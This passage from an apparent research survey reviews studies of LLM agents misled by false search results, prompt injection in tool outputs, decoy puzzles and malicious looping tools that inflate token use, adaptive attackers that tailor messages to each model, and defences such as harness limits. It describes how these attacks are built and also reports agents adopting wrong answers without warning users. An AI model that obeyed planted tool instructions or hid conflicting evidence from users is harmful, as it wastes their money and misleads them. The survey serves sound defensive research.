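Most errors in search results come with no warning, because a search engine returns a false page in the same form as a true one, whereas a program that crashes produces an error message. False pages are also harder to check than wrong sums. An agent can check a count of 167 primes by writing a second program, but to check a page it has to find other pages, which may disagree or be copied from one another. It must also weigh those pages against the model's own knowledge, even though agents often search because that knowledge may be out of date.

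### Pages that contradict the model's own knowledge

Researchers first studied this conflict by putting a wrong passage directly into the prompt. In *ClashEval* (2024), when GPT-4o's own answer was right and the passage was wrong, the model gave the passage's answer 60.8% of the time and kept its own 32.7%. Claude Opus resisted the wrong passages best, keeping its own answer 58.5% of the time.

Current models also adopt wrong answers from search results when they run the search themselves. Yang and colleagues, whose faulty interpreter experiment appeared in an earlier section, had the same 14 models answer 418 factual questions with a web search tool, and edited the results to support a preset wrong answer. When the wrong answer was plausible, such as a former chancellor in place of the current one, the models adopted it in 68.0% of the runs in which they saw it, almost twice the rate for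 the interpreter.

The edits also removed the right answer from the results, so a model that didn't already know it had little chance of finding it. It is fairer to count only questions that the model answered correctly without a tool. On those questions, the models still switched to the wrong answer 56.4% of the time. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, tested on 90 of the questions, switched 33% to 40% of the time.

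Some of this deference is sensible, because a model's memory may be out of date. But the models switched almost as often on facts that never change (53.9%) as on facts that change quickly (56.1%). Without a tool, all 14 models answered correctly that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II when they were given the edited results.

The models seem to reject answers of the wrong kind more reliably than false answers of the right kind. They adopted an invented name or an absurd number 36.9% of the time, but adopted an answer borrowed from an unrelated question, such as "11" when asked who the German chancellor is, only 12.6% of the time.

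The two Qwen reasoning models mentioned a conflict in 50% and 59% of the search runs in which they adopted the wrong answer, much less often than they did with the interpreter. They warned the user in only one of these 1,401 runs. Muse Glimmer 30B was the exception among the 14 models, warning the user in about half of its wrong answers.

How much a model defers to evidence also depends on how much weight the instructions give that evidence. In *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025), the same misleading clue overturned fewer correct answers when the prompt limited the tool's authority.

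### One wrong result, then honest ones

Yang and colleagues corrupted every search in a run. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a paper from an ICML 2026 workshop, covers the milder case of a single wrong output. The study began with successful runs on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. In each run, the researchers replaced one output that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with uncorrupted tools. Three models and six types of replacement gave 3,175 runs.

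The agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the judged runs. In 54.8% of the runs, or almost two thirds of the recoveries, they did so without saying that the earlier evidence was wrong. The choice of model mattered most, with GPT-4.1 recovering in 94–98% of cases and Llama-3.3-70B in 71–78%.

A silent recovery is hard to interpret. The agent may have found the right page later and dropped the wrong fact without comment, or it may have remembered the answer and never relied on the wrong output. HotpotQA dates from 2018, so models have had many chances to learn its facts. The user gets a correct answer either way, but the false statement stays uncorrected in the run's history and could mislead the agent if the user asks a follow-up question.

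Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant but usually failed to notice when fluent evidence was wrong, probably because they can detect only the first kind of problem from the output alone. Suppose an agent looks up who directed a film. If the search returns an empty page or an article about a river, the agent still has no director and must search again. If it returns a well-written article that names the wrong director, the agent can go on to the next step, and nothing looks wrong unless it compares the article with another source.

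The 87.5% also overstates how well the agent recovers, because it covers only runs that had originally succeeded. Suppose an agent with working tools answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. If it recovers in 87.5% of those 60, it gets 52 or 53 of the 100 right after a fault, assuming a fault never turns a wrong answer into a right one. Recovery is also easier in these runs because they favour questions the model can already answer without searching and questions for which a working search quickly finds the right page. However, some of these runs might have failed on a second attempt even without a fault, so the wrong output may not have caused all of the 12.5% that failed.

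Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, used HotpotQA without selecting successful runs. They also added a condition that most studies lack, in which the agent goes through the same loop but its tool calls return no evidence. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B, in F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one:

| What the searches return | F1 |
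|---|---|
| Correct pages | 44.8 |
| One wrong page, then correct pages | 39.1 |
| No evidence | 22.3 |
| Plausible wrong pages throughout | 9.5 |
| Off-target paragraphs throughout | 4.7 |

One early wrong page lowered the model's score by about an eighth, which supports the finding that agents mostly recover once their tools return correct results again. When the search tool kept returning wrong pages, the model did worse than with no evidence. GPT-4o likewise scored 65.8 with correct pages, 52.7 with no evidence and 2.8 with off-target paragraphs.

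The Qwen2.5-7B agent hedged more at the first step in runs that later failed, so it could express doubt and still follow the wrong evidence.

### One false page among many true ones

A false page on the open web usually competes with true ones, which should make it easier to reject. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested this with four invented worlds containing 15,476 articles on 77 websites. Because the laws, companies and events don't exist, no model could answer from memory. They put each of 587 questions to the agents ten times with ordinary search results and ten times with one false article at the top of the first results page. The agents could make up to 100 rounds of tool calls and were instructed to be sceptical and compare sources.

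One question is about the maximum penalty under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles give the correct figure of $2.5 million. The false article gives $8.7 million, cites a made-up review, and attributes the $2.5 million figure to an earlier draft of the law. GPT-4o searched once, read this article, and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the same wrong answer.

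The false article includes an explanation for the disagreement an agent would find. To reject it, the agent has to notice that no other article mentions the draft or the review. People could do this. On 50 questions from one world, they scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, though the sample is small and their instructions warned them that some articles would be plausible but false.

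*DRNOISE* (2026) makes the truth harder to assemble. Its 100 tasks resemble office research, such as finding the supplier that held a valid safety certificate and also delivered all its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the right answer, but no single document states it. The researchers then add one ordinary-looking summary that names the wrong supplier. The accuracy figures for both studies are:

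| Study | Model | Without the false page | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Ozgur | GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| | o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| | o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| | GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| *DRNOISE* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| | MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% |

(Shah and Ozgur also tested o4-mini and o1-mini, which answered almost nothing correctly in either condition.) Every model in the table except Qwen3-32B, which solved few tasks even without the false summary, lost far more than the seven points that models lost on search questions in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. This is probably because the false page here contains a specific wrong answer to the agent's exact question.

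The researchers behind *DRNOISE* also show mathematically how an agent that reasons well could still lose so much. Suppose that an agent always answers correctly once it has seen records that refute the false summary, and that it needs $m$ further searches to find them. If it stops with probability $s$ before each search, because it already has an answer, it gives the false answer with probability

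$$1 - (1-s)^m$$

With $s = 0.2$ and $m = 5$, that is about 67%. Without the summary, the same agent has no answer to stop at, so it keeps searching and solves every task. The false page causes failures by letting the agent finish early, so a larger search budget wouldn't help.

This can't be the whole explanation, because some agents in *DRNOISE* gave the false answer after their searches returned decisive evidence against it, as GPT-5 sometimes did in the invented worlds. The size of the drop also depends on the agent's software. GPT-5.4 lost 66 points with one research framework and 48 with another.

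Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents trust the top result because of its position, but they tested only that position. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the position of misleading documents in the search results given to agents that write long research reports. They counted an agent as fooled only if its report endorsed the false conclusion. Across six combinations of framework and model, this happened 66.2% of the time when the misleading documents were at the front of the results, 65.5% when they were spread throughout, and 64.5% when they were at the back. Position made very little difference here, though it may still matter for agents that read only one result.

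Timing mattered much more. The agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they saw it before starting the research and in 44.2% when they saw it while gathering evidence. The rate rose sharply when they saw it just before writing the report, with few steps left to check anything.

The models in these agents could recognise the documents as false when asked directly. Zhu, Li and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search access, including three that powered the agents, all classified it as misleading. The perfect detection rate therefore follows from the selection, but it does show that the agents could have detected the documents. Instead, they used them as material for the report without checking their claims.

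An accurate page can still mislead an agent if it answers a different question. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed benchmark questions slightly so that they had different answers, then added factual documents about the changed questions to the search collection. Accuracy on the original questions fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3. Checking the documents' facts doesn't help against this error because the facts are right, so the agent has to check that each document answers the question it was asked.

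### Does more reasoning help?

In experiments by Yang and colleagues, thinking reduced the share of known answers that wrong search results overturned, from 66% to 44% for one size of Qwen3 and from 75% to 39% for the other.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, report the opposite tendency. They added one of three kinds of distractor to prompts from 11 existing datasets, which included multi-document questions, competition maths and customer-service tasks. The distractor was a random document, an unrelated chat, or a "hard negative", a synthetic text that resembles the question but doesn't help to answer it. They filtered out any distractors that were useful.

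Hard negatives lowered scores the most for most models. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87.3% to 37.4% on Musique, a set of multi-step questions, and from 74.8% to 25.2% on the retail customer-service tasks. It fell only from 65.6% to 64.0% on SealQA, whose questions already come with messy search results.

The study's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, is for a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and is calculated with the harmonic mean, which gives very low scores a lot of weight. That model's score on the retail tasks fell from 10.2% to 0.8%, and this one result dominates the harmonic mean. With an ordinary average over the 11 datasets, the drop is about 45%, which is still severe.

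The more closely a distractor resembled the question, the more the models reasoned and the less accurate they were. Lee and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning makes performance worse in noisy conditions. But a confusing distractor could cause both the longer reasoning and the wrong answer. Testing this would require varying the amount of reasoning while keeping the distractor the same.

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to doing this. It collects questions for which real web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results, and tests models at different levels of reasoning effort. GPT-5 with tools reached 43.2% on the main set at its best effort level. More effort did not reliably improve accuracy, which often levelled off or fell early.

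These results are compatible if reasoning helps mainly when the model has something to compare the page with. Yang and colleagues' figures cover questions that the models could answer from memory, so the models already had a correct answer to compare with the page. On SealQA's questions, the evidence conflicts, and reasoning longer about the same pages doesn't show which is right.

### Believing a false lead or chasing it

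Agents that can search more, rather than only think more, differ in whether they do so when sources disagree. In the invented worlds, GPT-5 hardly reacted to the disagreement, making 6.45 tool calls on average without the false article and 6.61 with it. In *DRNOISE*, false answers went with shorter searches that covered fewer of the records, and the agents mostly believed the false page.

GPT-4o behaved very differently in Zhang, Wan and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment. When every search returned off-target paragraphs, it took an average of 7.81 steps out of a maximum of 8, so at least 81% of the runs must have used all eight. GPT-4o kept searching for a page that the tool would never return, although it could have answered many of the questions from memory.

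Which of the two reactions occurs seems to depend on whether the output looks like an answer. An agent stops searching when a false summary names a supplier, because it has what it was looking for, but tries again after a paragraph about something else because its question is still unanswered. This would also explain why agents notice missing evidence more often than fluent wrong evidence. However, these comparisons involve different models and tasks, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

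*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models also searched repeatedly when a question had no answer, and that noisy results led them to search even more. More reasoning made the models more accurate on questions that had answers but worse at recognising those that didn't. Lee and colleagues likewise found that giving a model tools such as a retriever and a calculator raised its scores on clean tasks but lowered them on noisy ones, partly because the agent kept calling the retriever and filled its context with more irrelevant text.

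Yang and colleagues' models tended to search more when the results were corrupted, but they usually still adopted the wrong answer. If the extra results all repeat the same error, they can seem to confirm it. Limiting the number of searches would reduce the extra searching, but it would not help an agent that accepts the first false page it reads.

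## Tool outputs written by an attacker

The false pages in the previous section misled agents with wrong facts. An attacker who controls a tool's output can also use it to give the agent new instructions or make it waste effort. In the primes example, a planted web page could contain an instruction to forward the user's emails, a false count of 167, or a claim that the count needs ten more rounds of checking.

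Tool outputs and the user's instructions reach the model as the same kind of text, which these attacks exploit. The harness labels each part with its origin, but the labels are part of the same input, and the model has to learn to respect them. If it doesn't, it may obey a sentence in an email as though the user had written it. False data can mislead even a model that respects the labels, because an agent calls a tool to use what it returns. An attacker who wants to waste the agent's effort can insert either an order to continue or a plausible but false report that the job isn't finished.

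The aims can also overlap, as when an attacker uses false data to waste a model's effort. *CODE* (2026) describes planting documents in a search collection to make a reasoning model deliberate for longer.

### Making an agent follow new instructions

Researchers still test this kind of prompt injection with *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 629 security test cases and 97 tasks involving simulated email, bank, travel and messaging accounts. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the benchmark places the attacker's text where untrusted content would normally appear, such as the body of an email. A program, rather than a model, then checks whether the attack worked by inspecting the accounts, for example to see whether money has moved.

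AgentDojo's original results are a poor guide to current agents, because its first attacks and defences were fairly simple and the agents ran on 2024 models. The benchmark is still useful, though. *StepGuard* (2026), which puts a separate guard model in front of every tool call, uses AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, to measure how often attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

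Evaluating a defence requires both measurements because an agent that ignored all instructions in tool outputs would resist every such attack but fail some of its ordinary tasks. AgentDyn deliberately includes helpful instructions from third parties. An everyday example is a software project's setup guide, which a coding agent has to follow before it can run the code.

### Orders from the user and orders from a tool

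In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) studied attacks that make an agent malfunction without doing anything obviously harmful. They planted instructions for the agent either to repeat its last action many times or to carry out an irrelevant one.

In 144 simulated tasks, the order to repeat raised the failure rate from 15.3% to 59.4% for agents based on GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 9.1% to 32.1% with GPT-4, and from 10.5% to 88.1% with Claude-2. But in these tests the order was part of the user's own message. The researchers also built two working agents, one for email and one for data files, and compared the same kinds of attack from different places:

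| Where the order appeared | Email agent: loop | Email agent: irrelevant action | Data agent: loop | Data agent: irrelevant action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 90% | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| Email or data file | 20% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent's memory | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even these early agents gave tool outputs less weight than user messages, so the high failure rates from the user's message overstate the danger from tools. The data agent ignored the order even when the file contained nothing else. Zhang, Tan and colleagues suspect the email agent was more vulnerable because its job is to read messages and act on them.

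The email agent did much worse when the order came through another agent. It fell into a loop in 80% of cases when the attacker controlled a data agent that passed its results on. This shows that an agent that resists an attack can still pass it on to one that doesn't. The attacker had more control over the text in this setup, so the result doesn't prove that agents trust one another more than they trust emails.

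The models are old, and the rates will have changed. The attacker also could not revise a text after it failed, so the test may be easier for the agent than a real attack.

### Decoy problems

An attack can waste computation without causing a loop or a wrong answer. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid an unrelated puzzle, with a plausible reason to solve it, in text that a model retrieved to answer a question. The model worked through the puzzle in its reasoning, which users often can't see, and then answered the question as usual.

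They tested nine reasoning models on factual questions and on longer problems such as murder mysteries. The largest increase was for OpenAI's o1 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, where reasoning rose 46-fold, from 160 to 7,440 tokens. On the murder mysteries it rose only sixfold, from 1,300 to 7,710. The puzzle added roughly 6,400 to 7,300 tokens on every set of questions, so the multiple depends mainly on how much reasoning the original question needed.

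Accuracy usually changed by only a few points. GPT-5's, for example, fell from 84% to 80% on questions about current facts. Larger changes included Claude 3.7's drop from 80% to 66% on the murder mysteries, though that is a difference of seven answers on about 50 problems.

Easier puzzles can distract models more than harder ones. In a preliminary test, three models spent an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku but 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues think that models keep going when a problem has many small steps that they can check. If that's right, the same may happen in debugging, where a model can keep running small tests.

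They then tried the attack on three coding agents, with the puzzle in a project's README file, in its code, or in a skill file (a set of instructions that an agent loads for a type of task). The generated programs passed all their tests in every condition. These are the results for skill files, the most effective location:

| Agent and model | Reasoning tokens, clean → attacked | Other output tokens, clean → attacked |
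|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 186 → 795 | 2,657 → 9,929 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 225 → 622 | 2,495 → 10,545 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 722 → 9,175 | 182 → 389 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that Claude Code is the most robust, because its reasoning hardly grew when the puzzle was in the README or the code. But its other output more than doubled in both cases. Coding agents sometimes wrote extra programs to solve the puzzle, so a count of reasoning tokens leaves out part of the extra work, and a success rate doesn't measure any of it.

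Newer models don't seem to resist the attack better. On the questions about current facts, Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7, and GPT-5 used 3,610, compared with 2,180 for o3-mini. GPT-5 and o3-mini each used 560 tokens without the attack, so GPT-5 spent more on the puzzle. The Claude comparison covers only tokens under attack, so part of the increase could come from the newer model reasoning longer about everything.

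### Tools that ask for another call

A malicious tool can keep an agent busy for much longer than a single puzzle can, because each output can prompt the next call. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) added 14 such tools to an agent's ordinary ones. Some required repeated confirmation, some sent the agent back to earlier stages of a review, and some added side tasks. Each call looked like reasonable quality control, but together the calls formed a loop. The tools' descriptions, which also reach the model as text, pushed the agent towards them too.

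With a general-purpose agent and 100 ordinary tools, the malicious ones raised token use by up to 14.6 times. The damage was greater in Qwen-Code, a coding agent with 44 ordinary tools. The researchers used seven programming problems that every model could solve in a standard installation:

| Model | Tokens without malicious tools | Tokens with them | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5 |
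| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4 |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4 |

A session could last 1,000 turns, so a loop could run much longer than under Kraishan's limit of 15 tool calls. Some runs used up their budget and produced no answer. The study covers only open-weight models because the terms of commercial services often forbid deliberately overloading them.

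The loops' effect on accuracy depended on the task. On GPQA, a set of science questions, most models kept 90% or more of their accuracy while using 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, three models fell below 10%. On AIME 2025, three lost more than 33 percentage points. Lee, Jang and colleagues suggest that maths and programming suffer more because they require repeated checking. Each check gives the malicious tools a chance to interfere, and the agent may run out of budget or spoil a correct solution while trying to improve it.

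*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that usually still lets the agent complete its task. The attack modifies ordinary tools so that each one returns its normal result only after a series of long, unnecessary calls. Six models attempted 464 single-tool queries from two benchmarks. In 76% to 96% of queries, depending on the model and benchmark, the agent made the unnecessary calls and still solved the task. With unmodified tools, it solved 84% to 100%.

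The attack multiplied output tokens by between 65 and 658. Mistral Large had the largest multiple, going from 87 tokens to 57,255, but that was the smallest total under attack in the study. The model with the smallest multiple used 85,037 tokens. As with the decoy puzzles, a large multiple can just mean that the task was short, so the number of extra tokens is more informative for someone paying the bill. The extra work also roughly halved the speed of other queries on the same machine.

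An attack can work even when the tool's output is true and contains no instructions. In *OverServe*, Yu, Mamo and colleagues (2026) multiplied an agent's requests by up to 93.88 using truthful reports that a process was still pending, although their attacker also wrote part of the user's prompt.

### Why extra calls cost so much

The cost of a loop grows faster than its length, because the harness sends the whole history to the model again at each step. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the total input over $N$ model calls, with an initial prompt of $P$ tokens and tool outputs of $T$ tokens each:

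$$NP + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}T$$

If the prompt has 2,000 tokens and each output has 500, ten calls process 42,500 input tokens and forty calls process 470,000. Four times as many calls therefore cost about eleven times as much, before any discount for reused computation.

In 69 attacked sessions with known prices, the median cost was $0.72 and the highest was $3.40. The most expensive of nine ordinary sessions cost $0.025, though these had a different task. When the researchers compared attacked and ordinary four-turn sessions, the attacks raised the cost by at most 31%, and one type of attack barely changed the cost or lowered it. Most of the money therefore seems to go on additional calls rather than longer outputs.

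### What the defences achieve

Detectors that look for harmful content mostly miss these attacks. When Zhang, Tan and colleagues asked a model whether an instruction was harmful, it caught every attempt to steal data but none of the orders to loop. When they asked about deliberate malfunction, it caught 20% of the orders to loop. Three guardrail products flagged none of the decoy puzzles that Kumar and colleagues showed them, and the monitors that Zhou and colleagues tried flagged under 3% of their runs. This isn't very surprising, since solving a Sudoku or rechecking a result is harmless in itself, and a detector can tell that it's wasteful only from the task and the rest of the run.

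Cleaning the retrieved text can remove a decoy but may also remove what the agent needs. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o delete irrelevant passages before the reasoning model saw them. When the decoy was closely tied to the surrounding text, deleting passages stopped the extra reasoning but cut accuracy from 60% to 30%. With generic decoys, the model still reasoned about six times as long as normal and got nothing right. Paraphrasing the text worked better, with reasoning at 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal length and accuracy at 40% to 50%. These accuracy figures are unreliable, because the same comparison lists 100% accuracy for an attack with no defence and 60% without an attack.

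Another approach is to shorten the model's reasoning. Lee, Jang and colleagues tried a method that blocks words such as "wait" and "check", which models often use to begin another round of thought. Token use still rose by up to 15 times, because the method shortens individual steps but the attack adds more steps.

Hard limits are more dependable because they don't require anyone to recognise the attack. Before each new model call, Zhang, Xia and colleagues had the harness check limits on prompt size, prompt growth since the last call, the number of repeated calls, and total spending. These limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks. In a live test, they blocked all 10 attacks and let all 20 ordinary four-step tasks finish. Longer tasks are harder to protect this way because legitimate work can also reach a fixed limit.

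An attack can also use everything a limit allows. Zhou and colleagues found that their attack still succeeded for most models under tight caps on tokens and calls, by filling whatever budget was left. So a $1 cap reduces a $3.40 loss to up to $1, and if the agent stops before it has an answer, the user also gets no answer.

Deleting old tool outputs saves money but can make agents fail tasks that depend on them. In tests by Zhang, Xia and colleagues, keeping the full history cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or compressing it. On 12 tasks that required earlier results, agents with deleted outputs completed only 2 with each of two model providers. When short factual summaries replaced the outputs, agents completed 10 tasks with one provider and 11 with the other. Fixed rules generated the summaries, so no model had to read the attacker's text to write them.

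Many developers haven't taken even the simple precautions. In a random sample of 95 public code repositories for connecting tools to agents, the same researchers found that only 17 had any of the four kinds of limit, and only one limited cost. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes agent programs with no cap on retries, which can run indefinitely even without an attacker.

### Attacks are not just bad luck

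An agent that copes well with ordinary faults may still be easy to attack. Suppose that it mishandles 2% of possible wrong outputs. If faults are random, it will cope 98% of the time. An attacker who knows one of the bad outputs can use it every time, and one who doesn't can search. With $k$ independent attempts, the chance of finding one is

$$1 - 0.98^k$$

which is about 18% for 10 attempts and 87% for 100. The average says how the agent handles a typical fault, but its security depends on the worst output that an attacker can find. For the same reason, an attack success rate means little unless it comes with the number of attempts.

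Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on attackers choosing and adapting tool outputs in *LoopTrap*. They planted text that made agents think their task was unfinished, using ten types of message, such as ones that understated the agent's progress or claimed authority. Eight models attempted 60 research tasks with simulated tools. The planted text multiplied the number of steps by 2.33 on average, ranging from 1.31 for GLM-5 to 3.50 for GPT-4o-mini. It had less effect on tasks with a clear test of completion, such as maths problems, than on open-ended ones.

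The best message differed a lot between models. One that claimed authority multiplied Kimi-K2-Thinking's steps by 2.80, while one that set up circular requirements slightly shortened its runs. If the attacker picks the most effective type for each model, the average multiple in these results rises from 2.33 to 3.14. (When the researchers tested this choice separately, it came to only 2.61.)

They then built an attacker that probes a model's weaknesses, writes a message for each task, and revises it after a failure. This raised the average to 3.57. The attack at least doubled the number of steps on 86.3% of tasks, compared with 71.7% for the best fixed message. The attacker had up to 20 rounds of three attempts each, but reached 79% within five rounds. Limiting each round to one attempt without feedback lowered its final success by 6.2 points.

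These figures suggest that adapting helps, but how much it helps is uncertain. Another attacker, which cycled through all ten types of message over 20 rounds, succeeded on only 56.7% of tasks. Since the ten include the best fixed message for each model, that attacker should have done about as well as the best message alone, and Xu, Zhu and colleagues don't explain why it didn't.

An attacker can also develop an attack on one model and then use it against another. Decoy text that Kumar and colleagues optimized for o1 made DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12 times as long, slightly more than the 10.5 times from text optimized for DeepSeek-R1 itself. The attacker can therefore make failed attempts where the victim can't notice them.

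The fault benchmarks in earlier sections don't include an attacker. Zhu and colleagues deliberately made ToolMaze's silent faults detectable, and Wang and colleagues didn't adapt their noise to each model. Retrying is also less useful against an attacker, who can return the same false value or a more convincing excuse the second time.

The attack results show how far an agent will follow a detour when every tool output encourages it, and how often it can do so while still giving the right answer. They don't show how often ordinary faults derail an agent, because the outputs that multiplied MiniMax-M2's token use by 142 contained instructions to keep going, whereas a broken interpreter usually just returns an error.

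## Loops and detours in recorded runs and deployed agents

Agents also get stuck when nobody is attacking them, including in ordinary benchmark runs, long simulations and everyday use. Records of these runs contain unplanned faults, and some records cover weeks of work, far longer than the experiments with injected faults. But the records usually include no matching run without the fault, so it is hard to tell whether an error caused a failure or only came before it.

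### Loops in 2023 and now

An early example comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave four simple agents, built on GPT-4 and Claude, 12 tasks such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet. One agent ended up in a repetitive loop on more than half of the tasks it didn't complete. The agents also often misdiagnosed errors, for example deciding that their login details were invalid when the mistake was in their own code.

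Models have improved a great deal since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's latest evaluations of public models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Loops may well have become rarer as a result, but general progress doesn't show how the remaining failed runs go wrong.

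In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent models on 160 bookkeeping tasks in invented companies, with 91 tools and up to 500 steps per task. They sorted 74 failures by the three best models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1, into types. None was a failure of tool use. Reasoning failures made up 59% to 79% of each model's total. In these, the model typically found the right documents but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

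In one example run, a correct tool output helped mislead Muse Spark 1.1. A law firm had booked $23,500 in contract lawyers' fees as an ordinary expense, when it should have recorded them as money advanced for a client. The model looked up the account for such advances, found a balance of zero, and saw that the supporting ledger also came to zero. It concluded that the balance needed no correction. But the balance would also be zero if the fees had been booked to the wrong account. The model never opened the document that established how the fees should be recorded.

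These results don't rule out detours. A language model did the sorting, and a run that wasted fifty calls before reaching a wrong conclusion could still count as a reasoning failure. The simulated software also had few real faults for agents to get stuck on.

However, Benchek and colleagues tried a second harness that blocked any call identical to an earlier one and included several other changes. It raised the average score of eight models by only 1.2 points. If identical repeats had been ruining many runs, blocking them should have helped more.

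### Why runs with tool errors fail more often

Tool errors were common in *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 108 tasks in 32 real applications, including calendars, online shops and databases. Each model attempted every task three times, with a limit of 100 turns. The best model at the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks.

The researchers counted calls to tools that didn't exist and calls that failed during execution. Every model made calls that failed. Across models, they found no significant link between the frequency of these failures and overall success. They suggest that error messages may even help, because a model can learn from them how a tool works. But most models succeeded less often in their runs with errors than in their runs without them, and the difference was largest for GPT-5.

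The two findings are compatible. A model that stops early encounters few errors but also completes few tasks, which weakens any link between errors and task completion across models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, averaged only 8.3 turns and completed 3.7% of the tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 20.2 turns.

The difference between runs by the same model is harder to interpret, because a hard task can cause both the errors and the failure. Suppose that 5% of all calls fail, that half of the tasks take 10 calls and half take 40, and that the errors do no harm at all. The chance of at least one error in $n$ calls is

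$$1 - 0.95^n$$

which is 40% for the short tasks and 87% for the long ones. Suppose also that agents complete 60% of the short tasks and 20% of the long ones. Then 33% of the runs with an error succeed, compared with 53% of the runs without one. The errors look as if they cost 20 points, although they cost nothing.

Length is only part of what makes a task hard. When Li and colleagues divided their tasks into three groups by average number of turns, the middle and longest groups were about equally difficult, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better on the longest tasks than on the middle ones. An unfamiliar application could also make a task harder. A model that doesn't understand how an online shop stores its products will make more invalid calls and be more likely to enter the wrong data in a call that works.

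*APEX-Accounting* contains a real case of this problem, with token use in place of errors. Raising the limit from $1 to $50 per task increased Claude Fable 5's score from 11.8% to 55.2%, so the extra tokens helped. Within a fixed budget, models still tended to score lower on the tasks where they used more tokens, because those tasks were harder.

A similar comparison for tool errors would look at several attempts by one model at the same task. Li and colleagues have three attempts at each task, but they pool the tasks in the comparison they report. Even their repeated attempts wouldn't settle the question, because a poor initial plan may lead a model to make more bad calls. Fault injection avoids this problem because the researcher, not the agent, decides which runs contain the fault.

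Some failed runs contain tool errors that had little to do with the failure. One task in *The Tool Decathlon* asks the agent to find the best of ten saved versions of a model and upload it with a results page. The designers had put easily fixable mistakes in the test code, so several tests at first returned "Error" instead of a score. Claude Sonnet 4 got past this and chose the right version. After 47 calls, it still failed the task because it didn't upload the images that the page needed. A count of failed runs with tool errors would include this one.

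Very long outputs can also lead to detours, even when they are correct. Depending on the model, 15% to 35% of runs in *The Tool Decathlon* contained an output too long for the harness to pass on whole, such as the full source of a web page or everything in a database. The harness cut these off at 100,000 characters and gave the agent tools to search the rest, by default 10,000 characters at a time.

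Most models succeeded less often in these runs. Li and colleagues report that most of them got trapped trying to process the output, although many of the tasks were simple, like comparing prices. Task difficulty is therefore a less convincing explanation for the lower success rates here than it is for errors, but the comparison still doesn't control for the task.

### What agents do right after a tool breaks

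An agent that switches to another tool after the first failure can't get stuck retrying the broken one. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured agents' first response to a failure in 300 cases. They took partly completed runs, replaced an important tool's output with an erroneous one, and added a substitute tool to the list. Although the runs were altered, some of the source material came from real users of an online agent service.

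Each of 12 models then chose its next action. It could switch to the substitute ("replace"), use some other tool for a different action ("alter"), try the same tool again ("retry"), decline to continue ("refuse"), or do something else. These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Replace | Alter | Retry | Refuse | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.0% | 18.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
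| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.7% | 16.7% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.7% | 14.7% | 4.3% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5 | 76.3% | 17.3% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.7% | 12.3% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3% | 28.3% | 24.3% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
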